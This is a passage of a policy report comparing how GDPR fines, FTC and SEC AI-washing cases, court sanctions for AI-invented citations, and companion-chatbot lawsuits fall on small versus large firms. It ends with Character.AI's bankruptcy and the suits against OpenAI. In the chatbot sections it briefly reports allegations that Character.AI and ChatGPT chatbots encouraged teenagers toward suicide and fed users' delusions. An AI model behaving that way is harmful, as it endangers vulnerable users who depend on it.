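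Fixed costs are the simplest explanation. Facebook said it added about 1,000 engineers, managers and lawyers in response to the GDPR, or around 3 percent of its staff at the end of 2018. A company of 30 people adds the same share by hiring one privacy specialist. At a company of ten, that share is only about a third of a full-time job, so the company has to pay a consultant or give the work to an employee who already has another job.

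Part of the fixed cost comes from the way the law is written. The GDPR requires firms to take measures "appropriate" to the risk but rarely specifies them. *Unlocking growth* (Decarolis and Firullo, 2025) reports interviews with technology companies and specialists, who said that interpreting the law costs more than the software needed to comply. Amazon paid for the study, and the interviews are too few to measure anything, but the finding is what one would expect from a law written this way.

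Consent rules may also put small firms at a disadvantage, because people may be readier to let a website use their personal data if they know its name. Frey made this argument to Tech Monitor. An early version of the Johnson study, quoted in MediaPost's *Fruit Of GDPR*, took the same argument from previous research. Shoppers may also prefer one large shop with a wide range to several specialised ones, because each new site brings another consent request.

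Web traffic data offer some support for the idea that consent requirements favor larger sites. Yun reviews a study of more than 6,000 websites in which smaller sites lost between 10 and 21 percent of their visits and popular ones lost between 2 and 9 percent. In another study Yun covers, transactions grew six times as much at larger websites as at smaller ones after the GDPR. Neither result shows that consent was the reason. Johnson and colleagues tested that explanation directly in the market for web vendors and found that consent requests did not account for the rise in concentration.

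The websites themselves chose to drop small vendors first. A website can be liable if a vendor misuses its visitors' data, so every vendor adds risk. According to a summary of the study by the German research institute ZEW, websites that faced greater penalties dropped more vendors, which suggests that they made the cuts out of fear of liability. That fear doesn't fully explain why the small vendors went first. Websites may have trusted Google to comply, or they may simply have found Google's product better and used the GDPR as an occasion to drop the others.

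Many small firms sell AI tools to larger ones, so rules that apply only to the larger firms can still affect them. A bank or hospital that fears a fine may ask a startup for security certificates and legal guarantees that no law requires of the startup. Exempting small firms from the rules would not prevent these requests.

### The French regulator's reply

CNIL's *GDPR* (2025), a discussion paper for an academic conference, accepts that large firms find it easier to comply. Its main objection is that most studies cover online advertising and other digital businesses that depend on personal data, so applying their results to the whole economy overstates the cost. This seems right, since the estimated increase in production costs is about an eighth as large in manufacturing as in software. The objection applies less to AI startups, which are closer to software and advertising than to manufacturing.

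CNIL also cites the 2.1 percent fall in profits as a sign that the costs were smaller than the industry claims. It says the figure applies to technology firms in the EU, but Frey and Presidente excluded EU firms from that estimate. The effect on a small European company could be larger or smaller.

CNIL also argues that complaints of high compliance costs and of weak enforcement cannot both be true in the same country, but they can if careful firms spend money to comply while careless ones ignore the law and go unpunished. Decarolis and Firullo report something like this from their interviews. They say small firms often do not comply because regulators watch them less closely, while large competitors bear the full cost. Trebbi and colleagues looked for the same pattern in US data and found little sign of it, so it may be specific to the GDPR or to the people Decarolis and Firullo interviewed.

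Most of the studies also leave out the benefits. CNIL mentions better cybersecurity, more customer trust and growth in companies that sell privacy tools. Frey and Presidente found more patents in technologies related to the GDPR, but they do not judge whether the law was worth its cost. Some of these benefits go to firms, and a small firm that avoids a serious data breach may gain more than it spent on compliance. But benefits to consumers, however large, don't change how the costs divide between small and large firms, so they are an argument for keeping the law and perhaps for exempting some firms from it.

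The GDPR's effects are also hard to measure. Johnson (2023), in *Economic research on privacy regulation*, names three difficulties: finding firms that the law did not affect, allowing for uneven compliance and enforcement, and observing behaviour when the law restricts data collection. Many firms outside the EU changed their practices too, so using them as a comparison probably understates the costs. Limits on data collection can overstate losses, because a site that is no longer allowed to track some visitors will record less traffic even if nobody has left. Johnson still concludes that most of the research documents harm to firms.

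### Fines by size of firm

By March 2025, a public list kept by the law firm CMS contained about 2,200 GDPR fines totaling roughly €5.6 billion. The list gives names and amounts but not revenue or staff numbers, so it is only a rough guide to firm size. It is also incomplete because some regulators do not publish every fine.

A few large companies account for most of the money in fines. Meta and its subsidiary WhatsApp received nine fines from the Irish regulator between 2021 and 2024, totaling about €2.85 billion, half of the sum on the list. Adding the largest fines on Amazon, TikTok, LinkedIn and Uber brings the share to about 80 percent. The other fines average around €500,000, and fines on companies such as H&M, which paid €35 million, raise that average considerably. More recently, Italy fined Meta €805 million over Facebook, according to *Facebook*, a notice from the Italian regulator,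 Garante Privacy. That is roughly half a percent of Meta's revenue in 2025.

Spain's regulator had imposed more than 900 of the fines on the list, far more than any other country's. Some went to banks and telephone companies, but many went to shops, bars, landlords' associations and private individuals, often for a badly placed security camera or an unwanted message. Fines of a few hundred or a few thousand euros are common.

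A €3,000 fine on a bar with €200,000 in revenue is 1.5 percent of that revenue, a larger share than Meta's record €1.2 billion fine was of Meta's. Fines are very rare, however. The GDPR covers more than 20 million firms, and with about 2,200 known fines in almost seven years, fewer than one firm in 9,000 received one. Meta received nine. The largest companies are therefore much more likely to be fined, but fines on large and small firms differ less as a share of revenue than they do in euros.

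### Appeals and collection

Ireland's regulator handles most of the biggest cases because Meta, TikTok and many other American and Chinese companies have their European headquarters in Ireland. The regulator cannot collect a fine until an Irish court confirms it, and an appeal delays confirmation. By early 2026, it had reportedly collected about €20 million of the more than €4 billion in fines it had imposed since 2020, or about half a percent.

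Appeals take years. Luxembourg's regulator fined Amazon €746 million in July 2021, and the first court to rule on Amazon's challenge upheld the fine in March 2025. In early 2026, WhatsApp was still contesting its €225 million fine from September 2021.

Delaying payment is worth much more to a company with a large fine. At an interest rate of 4 percent, putting off a payment of €1.2 billion for three years saves about €130 million, which would cover almost any legal bill. Putting off €5,000 for the same period saves about €550, less than most lawyers would charge to review the case. Spain also gives small defendants a reason not to fight, because its regulator takes 20 percent off a fine for admitting responsibility and another 20 percent for paying early. A €5,000 fine then falls to €3,000, and the case ends within weeks. This is a sensible offer for everyone involved, but it means small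 defendants pay much sooner than Meta, which is still in court.

Companies can also reduce a fine before a regulator imposes it. In 2019, the British regulator announced that it planned to fine British Airways £183 million for a data breach. It set the fine at £20 million after the airline had responded and the pandemic had damaged its business. The first figure may have been too high anyway, but a small firm is less likely to be able to afford a detailed reply.

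In September 2026, Italy's highest court issued three judgments that make it harder for firms to have privacy fines annulled on the ground that the regulator missed a deadline, according to Zazoom's *Privacy la Cassazione rafforza i poteri del Garante* (2026). Any firm with a lawyer can make this argument, so restricting it probably costs large firms more.

### OpenAI, Replika and Clearview

Italy has been the most active European country in privacy cases against AI companies. Its regulator began investigating ChatGPT in March 2023 and fined OpenAI €15 million in November 2024. According to ABC News' *Italy's privacy watchdog fines OpenAI for ChatGPT's violations*, the regulator found that OpenAI had trained ChatGPT on personal data without an adequate legal basis and had not told people enough about it. The regulator also ordered OpenAI to run a media campaign about how it trains its models.

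The fine was about 0.4 percent of OpenAI's reported 2024 revenue of $3.7 billion. OpenAI objected that the fine was nearly 20 times its Italian revenue in the relevant period. OpenAI could easily pay, but a company with similar sales in Italy and none elsewhere could not have.

OpenAI challenged the decision, and a court in Rome suspended the fine in March 2025, according to Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026). The court annulled the fine on 18 March 2026. It also annulled the requirement to run a media campaign, according to *OpenAI Prevails in Landmark Italian AI and GDPR Enforcement Case* (2026), a notice from Wilson Sonsini, the law firm that represented OpenAI.

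*Italian court annuls €15M OpenAI GDPR fine on jurisdictional grounds* (Rijo, 2026), from the marketing news site PPC Land, reports that the court held that Italy had no jurisdiction. The court did not find that OpenAI had complied with the GDPR. Under the GDPR's "one-stop-shop" rule, a company with its main European office in one country answers chiefly to that country's regulator. OpenAI had no such office when it released ChatGPT, but it set one up in Ireland before the Italian regulator reached its decision. According to Rijo, the court held that this was enough to end Italy's authority over the case.

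The ruling benefits companies that can open a real European headquarters, which most small foreign firms cannot justify. A foreign firm without an office in the EU has no lead regulator, so each national regulator can fine it separately. A small European firm normally deals only with the regulator in its own country.

Italy's regulator blocked Replika, a companion chatbot made by the American startup Luka, in February 2023. In May 2025 it announced a €5 million fine because Luka had lacked a valid legal basis for using personal data and had no effective age check. Luka does not publish its revenue, but the fine would exceed 4 percent of it if the company made less than €125 million a year, which is likely for a startup of its size. The fine was a third of OpenAI's, but almost certainly a much larger share of the company's revenue.

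Small and mid-sized AI companies do not always pay that much. In July 2026, Italy fined the company behind Character.AI, another companion chatbot, only €158,000. Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *AI* lists inadequate information for users, a late risk assessment, late appointment of an EU representative and weak protection of minors. These failings overlap with Luka's, yet its fine was more than 30 times as large. The main difference seems to be that Luka had no valid legal basis for using the data, which is a more serious violation than a late document. Size cannot explain the gap, because Character.AI was at least as well known and had more money behind it.

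Clearview AI, an American facial-recognition company, has faced the heaviest fines relative to its size and has paid none of them. It built its database by collecting billions of photographs from the internet without asking the people in them. Italy, Greece and France each fined it €20 million in 2022, France added €5.2 million in 2023 when the company did not comply, and the Netherlands fined it €30.5 million in 2024. The fines total €95.7 million, about six times the $16 million in annual revenue it reportedly had at the end of 2024. The table compares the cases, using worldwide revenue for the nearest available year.

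| Company | Fine | Share of annual revenue | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon (2021) | €746 million | 0.2% | Upheld by the first court in 2025 |
| Meta (2023) | €1.2 billion | 1.1% | Under appeal |
| TikTok (2025) | €530 million | 0.4% of its parent's revenue | Under appeal |
| OpenAI (2024) | €15 million | 0.4% | Annulled in 2026 |
| Luka (2025) | €5 million | Over 4% if revenue was below €125 million | Announced in May 2025 |
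| Clearview (2022–2024) | €95.7 million in total | About 600% | Unpaid |

Clearview has some money, but EU regulators cannot reach it because the company has no office, staff or bank account in the EU. Clearview also maintains that the GDPR does not apply to it. The Dutch regulator said in 2024 that it was looking into whether it could hold Clearview's directors personally liable. A fine on this scale would have closed a European startup with the same revenue, because regulators could have reached its assets.

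## US penalties for misleading AI claims and fabricated court citations

In the US, the first penalties for misleading claims about AI and for court filings with AI-invented citations fell mostly on startups, sellers of get-rich schemes, lawyers and people representing themselves. Europe's largest privacy fines, by contrast, went to some of the world's largest companies. Both kinds of US case could be brought under existing rules. The Federal Trade Commission Act bans deceptive practices by businesses of any size, and court rules make whoever signs a filing responsible for its contents.

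### The Federal Trade Commission's cases

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces consumer protection law across most of the US economy. In September 2024 it announced five AI cases under the name Operation AI Comply. All five defendants were small, although Lina Khan, the FTC's chair at the time, had argued for going after the "mob boss". Three of them promised customers an income from online shops that used AI software. FTC staff called such business opportunity schemes "oldies but not-so-goodies", according to the law firm Reed Smith. The other two were DoNotPay, which advertised "the world's first robot lawyer", and Rytr, a writing tool that could generate customer reviews.

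More cases followed under Andrew Ferguson, who became FTC chair in January 2025. DLA Piper's *FTC AI-washing action underscores enforcement in business-to-business context* (2026) counts 13 cases of "AI washing", meaning false or exaggerated claims about AI, between 2024 and May 2026. Fleischaker's *"Operation AI Comply" 2 Years Later* (2026) counts more than a dozen in 2025 alone, presumably using a looser definition.

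The table lists the main cases. Many of the outcomes come from *Testimony of the Federal Trade Commission* (2026), which the agency gave to a Senate committee. The sums for Click Profit and Growth Cave are less certain because they come from the unsigned tracker State of AI and the trade site Everything-PR. "Ban" means a ban on selling business opportunities.

| Company | Product | Size | Outcome |
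|---|---|---|---|
| DoNotPay | "Robot lawyer" subscription | Startup | $193,000 |
| Rytr | AI writing tool | Small company | Had to drop its review generator; FTC set the order aside in 2025 |
| FBA Machine | Online shops | Scheme seller | $15.7 million judgment, partly suspended; ban |
| Ascend Ecom | Online shops | Scheme seller | Ban |
| Ecommerce Empire Builders | Training and online shops | Scheme seller | Ban; assets surrendered for refunds |
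| Evolv | Security scanners | Mid-sized, on Nasdaq | No payment |
| IntelliVision | Facial recognition | Part of a larger group | No payment |
| accessiBe | Website accessibility tool | Startup | $1 million |
| Click Profit | Online shops | Scheme seller | Over $20 million |
| Workado | Detector of AI-written text | Small company | No payment |
| Growth Cave | Online-course businesses | Scheme seller | $48.6 million, partly suspended |
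| Air AI | Customer-service AI and business opportunities | Startup | $18 million judgment, $50,000 payable; ban |
| Cox Media Group | "Active Listening" advertising | Large | $880,000 |
| MindSift; 1010 Digital Works | Marketing for the same service | Small companies | $25,000 each |

Twelve of these 15 companies were startups, small firms or scheme sellers. The other three were Evolv, IntelliVision and Cox. This classification is rough because few of the companies publish accounts. None of the 15 is a frontier developer.

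The largest judgments are much bigger than the sums defendants paid. Air AI agreed to an $18 million judgment, but according to the FTC its operators have to pay only $50,000 because they cannot afford the rest. The agency suspended all of a $500,000 privacy penalty against Apitor, a maker of robot toys, for the same reason. Small defendants like these are largely judgment-proof, meaning too poor to pay for the harm they cause. The ban is probably the heavier penalty for them, since it ends that line of business.

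Cox, which owns television and radio stations, told small businesses that its "Active Listening" service could target advertisements using conversations picked up by smart devices. The FTC alleged that the service used no voice data and that Cox was reselling email lists from data brokers. In August 2026, the FTC finalised orders worth $930,000 against Cox and two marketing firms that worked with it (FTC, 2026). Cox's share was $880,000, and each marketing firm's was $25,000, according to *A Look at the FTC's Current Approach to AI Regulation* (DiResta, 2026). For a firm with $1 million in revenue, $25,000 is 2.5 percent. Cox's payment is 2.5 percent of about $35 million, and a national broadcaster's revenue is far higher than that.

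### The Securities and Exchange Commission's cases

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, brought its first AI-washing cases in March 2024. The defendants were Delphia, an automated investment adviser in Toronto, and Global Predictions, an online adviser in San Francisco (Fortune, 2024). Delphia paid $225,000 and Global Predictions paid $175,000. Later that year the SEC charged the founder of Joonko, a recruitment startup, and settled with Rimar Capital, a small investment adviser.

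In January 2025 the SEC settled with Presto Automation, which had overstated how well its AI took orders at drive-through restaurants. Presto had been listed on Nasdaq but was short of money, and the SEC imposed no fine. That April the agency charged the founder of Nate, a shopping app, alleging that he told investors AI was completing purchases that workers in the Philippines were making by hand. Five of these six cases concern small private companies or their founders, and the sixth company, Presto, was not large either.

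When the SEC announced the Delphia case, its enforcement director warned listed companies about AI claims. Such claims were still a priority for the SEC's technology unit in August 2026, according to Fleischaker. Large companies have more to fear from their shareholders, who filed several class actions over AI claims in 2026. Startups without publicly traded shares seldom face such suits.

### Why small sellers came first

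The FTC does pursue large companies over other matters, so a general reluctance to sue them can't explain why so few appear in the AI cases. In September 2025, Amazon agreed to pay $2.5 billion, about 0.4 percent of its 2024 revenue, to settle claims that it had enrolled people in Prime without their consent.

Small sellers' cruder claims are part of the answer. Workado advertised a detector as nearly 99 percent accurate, but the FTC said it did no better than a coin flip. Growth Cave promised software that would automate nearly all the work of running an online course, but customers had to upload advertisements and enter messages themselves. Six of the 12 small defendants sold promises of income that would have been illegal even without any mention of AI. A large company can also make an equally crude claim and get caught, as Cox did, although its small partners supplied some of the sales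 material.

Large firms also have lawyers who check their advertising. Fleischaker advises companies to review websites, pitch decks and investor-call scripts, and to keep test results that support each claim. A big company has staff for this, while a startup's founder may write the website alone. When a large firm does overstate a claim, the matter may go to the National Advertising Division, an industry body whose recommendations are not legally binding. In 2025 it recommended that Apple change or drop its claim that certain AI features were "available now", but Apple paid no fine.

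The cost of litigation gives small firms a reason to settle even when the FTC's case is weak, and it gives the FTC a reason to settle too. Since a Supreme Court ruling in 2021, the agency can't go straight to court for refunds when a company has broken only the general ban on deception. As DLA Piper explains, the agency must first win an administrative order and then file a second case. A defendant with a large legal budget could make that process very slow. The rules on telemarketing and business opportunities give the FTC a quicker way to get money, which helps explain why the sellers of income schemes have the largest judgments.

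Rytr is the best example of a small firm accepting a penalty it might have defeated. The FTC argued in 2024 that the company had given others the means to deceive consumers, and Rytr agreed to stop offering its review generator. Commissioner Ferguson dissented, writing that the same theory would condemn makers of pencils and printers. A year later, the FTC's new leadership concluded that the complaint had not described a violation. The FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* notes that the agency had not alleged that anyone published a false review made with the tool, or that Rytr knew of one.

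The reversal followed a change of administration and a White House instruction to review orders that burden AI innovation, so it doesn't by itself show that the original case was bad. The complaint had some evidence of suspicious use, since some users had generated hundreds or thousands of reviews. Still, Rytr lost a product for a year, and no court ever tested the legal theory behind the complaint.

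The FTC can also use settlements to establish standard terms with few resources, although settlements don't bind other companies as a court precedent would. DLA Piper's *FTC resolves another case involving "AI-washing"* (2026) found nearly identical language on AI claims in the orders against Growth Cave and three earlier scheme sellers.

Crude claims seem enough to explain the cases against the scheme sellers. Legal review and the cost of a defence probably mattered more for DoNotPay, Rytr, accessiBe and Workado, which sold working products. Politics matters too, because an agency ordered not to burden AI innovation will prefer pursuing fraud to challenging the design of widely used models.

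That preference may be weakening. In July 2026 the FTC proposed a policy statement under which an AI company could be deceiving users if it steers a system's answers toward undisclosed goals. This theory would most naturally apply to companies that build general-purpose models. The agency also subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026, and states have sued chatbot companies over other harms.

### How the SEC treated large and small brokers

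*Evidence from SEC Enforcement Against Broker-Dealers* (Gadinis, 2012) compared how the SEC treated large and small firms for the same offence. It used SEC actions against investment banks and brokerage houses up to April 2007, just before the financial crisis.

Gadinis found that 40 percent of SEC actions against big firms targeted only the company, compared with 10 percent for smaller firms. In the other cases, the SEC pursued individuals, either alone or along with the company. For the same violation and similar harm to investors, big firms and their employees were also more likely to face an administrative proceeding rather than a court case. This mattered because a court injunction more often led to a ban from the industry. Even within administrative cases, defendants from big firms were less likely to be banned. *Is Investor Protection the Top Priority of SEC Enforcement?* (Gadinis,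 2009), an earlier version of the work, treated firms with listed shares as the big ones.

Some of this may be because responsibility is easier to trace in a small firm. At a brokerage with ten staff, the owner often committed or approved the violation, whereas responsibility in a large bank is harder to pin down. That might justify bringing more cases against large firms alone, without charging individuals. It doesn't justify treating an individual employee more lightly for working at a large firm, a difference Gadinis calls harder to defend. His comparison may miss differences in the strength of the evidence or in how far defendants cooperated. It also covers only cases that the SEC brought, so it can't show which firms the agency left alone.

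The AI cases fit his pattern loosely. The FTC banned the owners of Air AI, FBA Machine and Ascend from selling business opportunities, and the SEC charged the founders of Joonko and Nate personally. Cox had to pay and stop making false claims, but the FTC announced no action against its executives. However, the agency accused FBA Machine and Ascend of taking a combined total of more than $40 million from consumers, so the cases are too different to show favouritism.

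### Citations that AI invented

The smallest actors to face penalties over AI are lawyers in small practices and people who go to court without a lawyer. Language models sometimes invent convincing court citations. In *Mata v. Avianca*, two New York lawyers used ChatGPT for research, partly, they said, because their research subscription covered little federal case law. They cited at least six decisions that didn't exist and stood by the citations when challenged. In June 2023 the judge ordered them and their firm to pay $5,000 for acting in bad faith.

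Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, collects court decisions involving AI hallucinations from around the world. Ochsner's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* reported 712 cases in December 2025, with five or six arriving a day. Charlotin's database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, listed 1,455 by 17 May 2026. By October the total was 2,184, including 1,492 in the US, according to Vaquill AI, a legal data company that analysed the database.

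People without a lawyer account for 885 of the US cases, or 59 percent, and lawyers for 587. Lawyers accounted for 14 cases in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026. The database does not record law firm size, so it can't show how many of the 587 cases involve small practices.

Lawyers in small practices may be more exposed because they have fewer colleagues to check a filing and less money for research services, though large firms also file invented citations. In 2025 a court-appointed official in California ordered K&L Gates, one of the largest US law firms, and a smaller firm to pay about $31,000 over invented citations. Expensive software doesn't fully prevent errors either. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* cites research in which specialist legal tools gave false or unsupported answers 17 to 33 percent of the time.

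Court sanctions are usually modest. Of the 587 US cases involving lawyers, only 158 have a recorded payment, with a median of $3,000, and 116 led to a professional sanction. Many of the others ended with a warning. In November 2026, Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reported that a Delaware judge imposed $3,000 in sanctions on two lawyers but spared a third, who had received the brief at the last minute and accepted responsibility anyway.

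The most serious cases cost far more. In *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, an Oregon court permanently dismissed the claims, and the payments, including legal fees, eventually reached about $110,000. Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K* describes a New York lawyer who also received sanctions that ended the case. People without lawyers can lose their cases too. A Maine court dismissed one such person's complaint and ordered them to pay the other side's legal fees.

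A $3,000 sanction is trivial for K&L Gates but painful for someone who couldn't afford a lawyer. Suspension is also harder on a sole practitioner, who would lose the income from the affected cases, than on a large firm, which could hand them to colleagues. In 2026, a federal appeals court suspended two lawyers from practising before it for six months and made each pay $2,500.

The database is a limited measure of who gets punished. It covers only filings where a court noticed the problem, and nobody knows how many filings use AI without trouble. Judges may also notice errors more often in poorly written filings from people without lawyers.

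### Why the user pays

Courts penalise the user because the user signed the filing. Under Rule 11 of the federal court rules, a signature certifies that the signer has made a reasonable inquiry into the facts and law. The duty is the same whether an invented case came from a chatbot, a legal database or an assistant. A judge quoted by LawNext said it is "the lawyer's duty to read cases" before citing them. The developer made no promise to the court and usually has no part in the lawsuit.

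There is a good practical case for this rule because a lawyer can look up a citation in minutes, whereas a developer doesn't know which of its model's answers will end up in court. Fake citations also waste opponents' and judges' time and money, as a New York judge warned in a ruling reported by Citizen Digital's *Courts cracking down on AI-assisted legal briefs*. The rule also rewards honesty. The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, sanctioned one lawyer $2,500 and wrote that the sanction would probably have been smaller if the lawyer had been more forthcoming.

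The argument is weaker for people without legal training, who may not know that they need to check citations or how to do it. Charlotin thinks AI has improved access to justice despite the errors, so heavy sanctions could discourage people who benefit from it. Developers know that their models invent sources and could do more to prevent it, but sanctioning users gives developers little direct reason to do so.

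Consumer law fills part of that gap. The FTC's proposed policy statement says a company may be deceiving customers if it misrepresents how likely its system is to be wrong. The FTC made DoNotPay pay for claims such as telling consumers they could "sue for assault without a lawyer". A customer who believed that advertisement and cited a fabricated case in a court filing would still be accountable to the judge.

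## Similar harms, firms of different size: companion chatbots and sexual deepfakes

Two groups of cases from 2024 to 2026 test the effect of a firm's size more fairly than the suits against Ross and Anthropic. In the first, families and states accused both Character.AI, a startup, and OpenAI of running chatbots that harmed young or vulnerable users. In the second, authorities pursued both small "nudify" websites and xAI, the developer of the chatbot Grok, over tools that turn photographs of real people into sexual images. Character.AI went bankrupt while OpenAI kept raising money, which fits the claim that the law is harder on startups. The nudify sites fit it less well, because authorities often couldn't find the people who ran them.

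### The suits against Character.AI

Character.AI lets people chat with invented characters, including ones that act as friends, therapists or romantic partners. Two former Google researchers founded the company, Character Technologies, in 2021. It raised $150 million in 2023 at a valuation of $1 billion, according to *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* (Koebler, 2026). Andreessen Horowitz, the firm McCune wrote for, led that round. In August 2024 Google licensed the company's technology and rehired both founders.

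Megan Garcia sued Character.AI and Google in Florida in October 2024, after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. He had formed an intense attachment to one of the app's characters. Garcia (2025) told a Senate committee that the companies could have built in safeguards and crisis protocols. Character.AI argued that the First Amendment protected its chatbots' output, but in May 2025 the judge let most of the case go ahead. Families in Texas had also sued by then, and Bloomberg Law's *Character.AI, Google Sued Again Over Chatbot Harm to Children* (2025) reported three more complaints that September.

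The company stopped offering open-ended chats to users under 18 in late 2025. Fortune (2026) reported that the company and Google agreed in principle in January 2026 to settle several of the families' suits. The terms are secret, the filings contain no admission of liability, and no court has decided whether the chatbots caused the harm.

Governments kept up the pressure on the company after the settlement. Kentucky sued on 8 January 2026. According to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz, the state alleges that the company lacked age checks and parental consent and hid facts about its use of children's data. Pennsylvania's State Board of Medicine went to court in May. In July, Italy imposed a €158,000 privacy fine, which was less than the company was losing in a day.

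### How much the law contributed to the bankruptcy

Character Technologies filed on 12 October 2026 for Chapter 11 bankruptcy, which lets a company keep operating while a court supervises its sale or reorganisation. It had more than $50 million in debt and blamed high development costs, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*. But CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* quotes a statement in which its chief executive blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds". A court filing the next day cited high costs, "coupled with potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement".

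The chief executive, Colin Adams, also gave the court a sworn declaration whose figures allow a rough test of these explanations. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) collects the main figures from 404 Media's reporting. From January to August 2026, the company spent $56.1 million on computing and $19.7 million on pay. By August it was losing $8 million to $9 million a month, even though its monthly revenue had reached a peak of $5.3 million.

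| Monthly figure, 2026 | Amount |
|---|---|
| Revenue in August, the highest ever | $5.3 million |
| Computing, January–August average | $7.0 million |
| Pay, January–August average | $2.5 million |
| Computing and pay minus peak revenue | $4.2 million |
| Operating loss in August | $8–9 million |

Computing alone cost more each month than the company had ever earned in a month. Even with no legal or other expenses, it would have lost about $4 million a month. The gap was even wider before the first family sued. Computing cost $13.8 million a month in 2024, while subscriptions brought in about $0.6 million that January. Koebler reports that the company described the business as unsustainable even without its legal problems.

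But many AI companies lose money for years and survive by raising more. According to *Character.ai loses $8m a month despite $2.5m in monthly ad sales* (Rijo, 2026), the lawsuits and regulators scared investors away. To cover losses of $8 million a month, the company needed about $100 million a year, less than it had raised in a single round in 2023. The lawsuits may have done more damage by cutting off investment than through legal bills. Ross's founders said this had happened to them.

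Investors might have stayed away for other reasons. Both founders had left for Google before Garcia sued. The company had also stopped developing its own foundation models and was adapting open-weight ones, which any competitor could download. Disney had demanded in 2025 that the company stop using Disney characters. Many employees resigned because they doubted the company would last, and Disney hired the company's previous chief executive before the bankruptcy filing.

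The law may also have reduced revenue, since the company closed its main product to teenagers under pressure from parents and regulators. Monthly advertising revenue still rose from $0.5 million in July 2025 to $2.5 million in August 2026, a period that includes the ban on teenage chats, though it might have risen faster without the ban.

Adams is a turnaround adviser who took over after most of these events, so he has little reason to excuse the old management, but he does have an interest in persuading a judge to approve a quick sale. On his figures, the law probably hastened the bankruptcy without creating the losses behind it. Without any lawsuits, Character.AI would still have needed new investors or a much cheaper product.

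### The sale of users' chats

In bankruptcy court, two days after the filing, the attorneys general of 39 states and the District of Columbia set out nine conditions for any sale. According to *Character.ai faces 40 attorneys general over who can buy its users' chats* (Rijo, 2026), these included effective age checks, the removal of characters posing as therapists, doctors or lawyers, and limits on training models with users' chats.

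In November the company chose Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, which had existed for one day, as the opening bidder for its app. Hong (2026) reported in *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday* that the bidder offered $10 million in cash, would get $350,000 if another bidder won, and accepted no privacy limits on how it could use or resell the data. The app had more than 21 million US accounts, including more than 2.1 million belonging to registered minors, according to *Attorney General Bonta Opposes Asset Sale of Character.AI Amid Child Safety Concerns* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026). By then 42 attorneys general opposed the sale, arguing that state law barred the company from selling minors' chats and other sensitive data, and that the app couldn't be transferred without the safeguards that state chatbot laws require.

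The judge accepted Smirks and Pangs as the opening bidder on condition that the company name its backer. Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* that the backer was Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm.

Smirks and Pangs won the auction on 1 December with a bid worth more than $32 million. It included $24.7 million in cash, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). Disney will pay another $20 million for a licence to some of the company's technology and for certain legal claims. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the company says the buyer will not receive the accounts or data of users under 18. Both sales still need court approval, at a hearing on 7 and 8 December.

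The states therefore appear to have won their most important demand within weeks, before any judge ruled on it. But the exclusion may miss many children, because the attorneys general say some minors' data may be filed as adult data. Adult users' chats will go to the buyer with the app.

The two bids total about $52 million, a twentieth of the company's 2023 valuation and roughly the amount of debt it reported. The company is seeking to sell its assets "free and clear" of existing claims, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). Anyone with an unpaid claim over past harm would then have to share the proceeds with other creditors and couldn't pursue the new owner. States can usually continue consumer-protection cases against a bankrupt company, but they can't collect money from it outside the bankruptcy. The company therefore has little with which to pay a judgment,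 even though 12 million people a month still use its app.

### Similar suits against OpenAI

The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, sued OpenAI in California in August 2025, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged him and helped him plan his death. OpenAI denied causing his death and said he had broken its terms of use. Seven more suits followed that November, some from families and some from users who said the chatbot had fed their delusions. By November 2026, at least eight states had also sued OpenAI over similar harms. California's suit that month concerns cybersecurity (Associated Press, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, 2026).

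Regulators scrutinized larger firms as well as the startup, Character.AI. In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission demanded information about companion chatbots from seven companies, including Character.AI, OpenAI, Meta and xAI. If anything, OpenAI attracted more state lawsuits than Character.AI, perhaps because it has far more users and more money to pay.

OpenAI could afford those suits. In February 2026, six months after Raine's parents sued, it announced $110 billion in new investment. Its 2025 revenue was reportedly about $13 billion, and it spent about $8 billion more than it took in. Bot Mutiny notes Koebler's argument that Character.AI's costs are typical of the industry, and that the real difference between the companies is access to money, because OpenAI and Anthropic have repeatedly raised new cash, while Google and Meta can subsidise AI with advertising.

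That is partly right, but OpenAI's finances were also healthier. It lost about 60 cents per dollar of revenue in 2025, while Character.AI was losing more than $1.50 per dollar in August 2026. An investor might have preferred OpenAI even if nobody had sued either company.

A given settlement also hurts a company more when its revenue is smaller. Damages for a death, like the statutory minimum in copyright, are not reduced for small defendants. If ten families each settled for $10 million, an invented figure, the $100 million total would be less than 1 percent of OpenAI's 2025 revenue but more than a year and a half of Character.AI's revenue at its best monthly rate.

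Character.AI also had to change its product more than OpenAI did. OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025 and kept teenagers as users, while Character.AI stopped offering teenagers open-ended chats, the main feature of its app. ChatGPT's many other uses, such as homework and programming, probably made it easier for OpenAI to restrict risky conversations without losing most of its younger users.

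Google may be a better comparison than OpenAI, because families sued it and Character.AI together over the same chatbots, and both companies joined the same settlement. Google's part in the alleged harm was less direct, since it licensed the technology and employed the founders but did not run the app. Still, claims over the same deaths threatened Character.AI's funding but were a minor expense for Google, with no visible effect on its business.

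Character.AI filed for bankruptcy almost exactly two years after Garcia sued. The families' suits against OpenAI began ten months after hers, so their outcome may still change how the two companies' penalties compare. The suits are unlikely to bankrupt OpenAI, because it could pay a very large settlement from the money it has raised since the first suit.

### Small nudify websites

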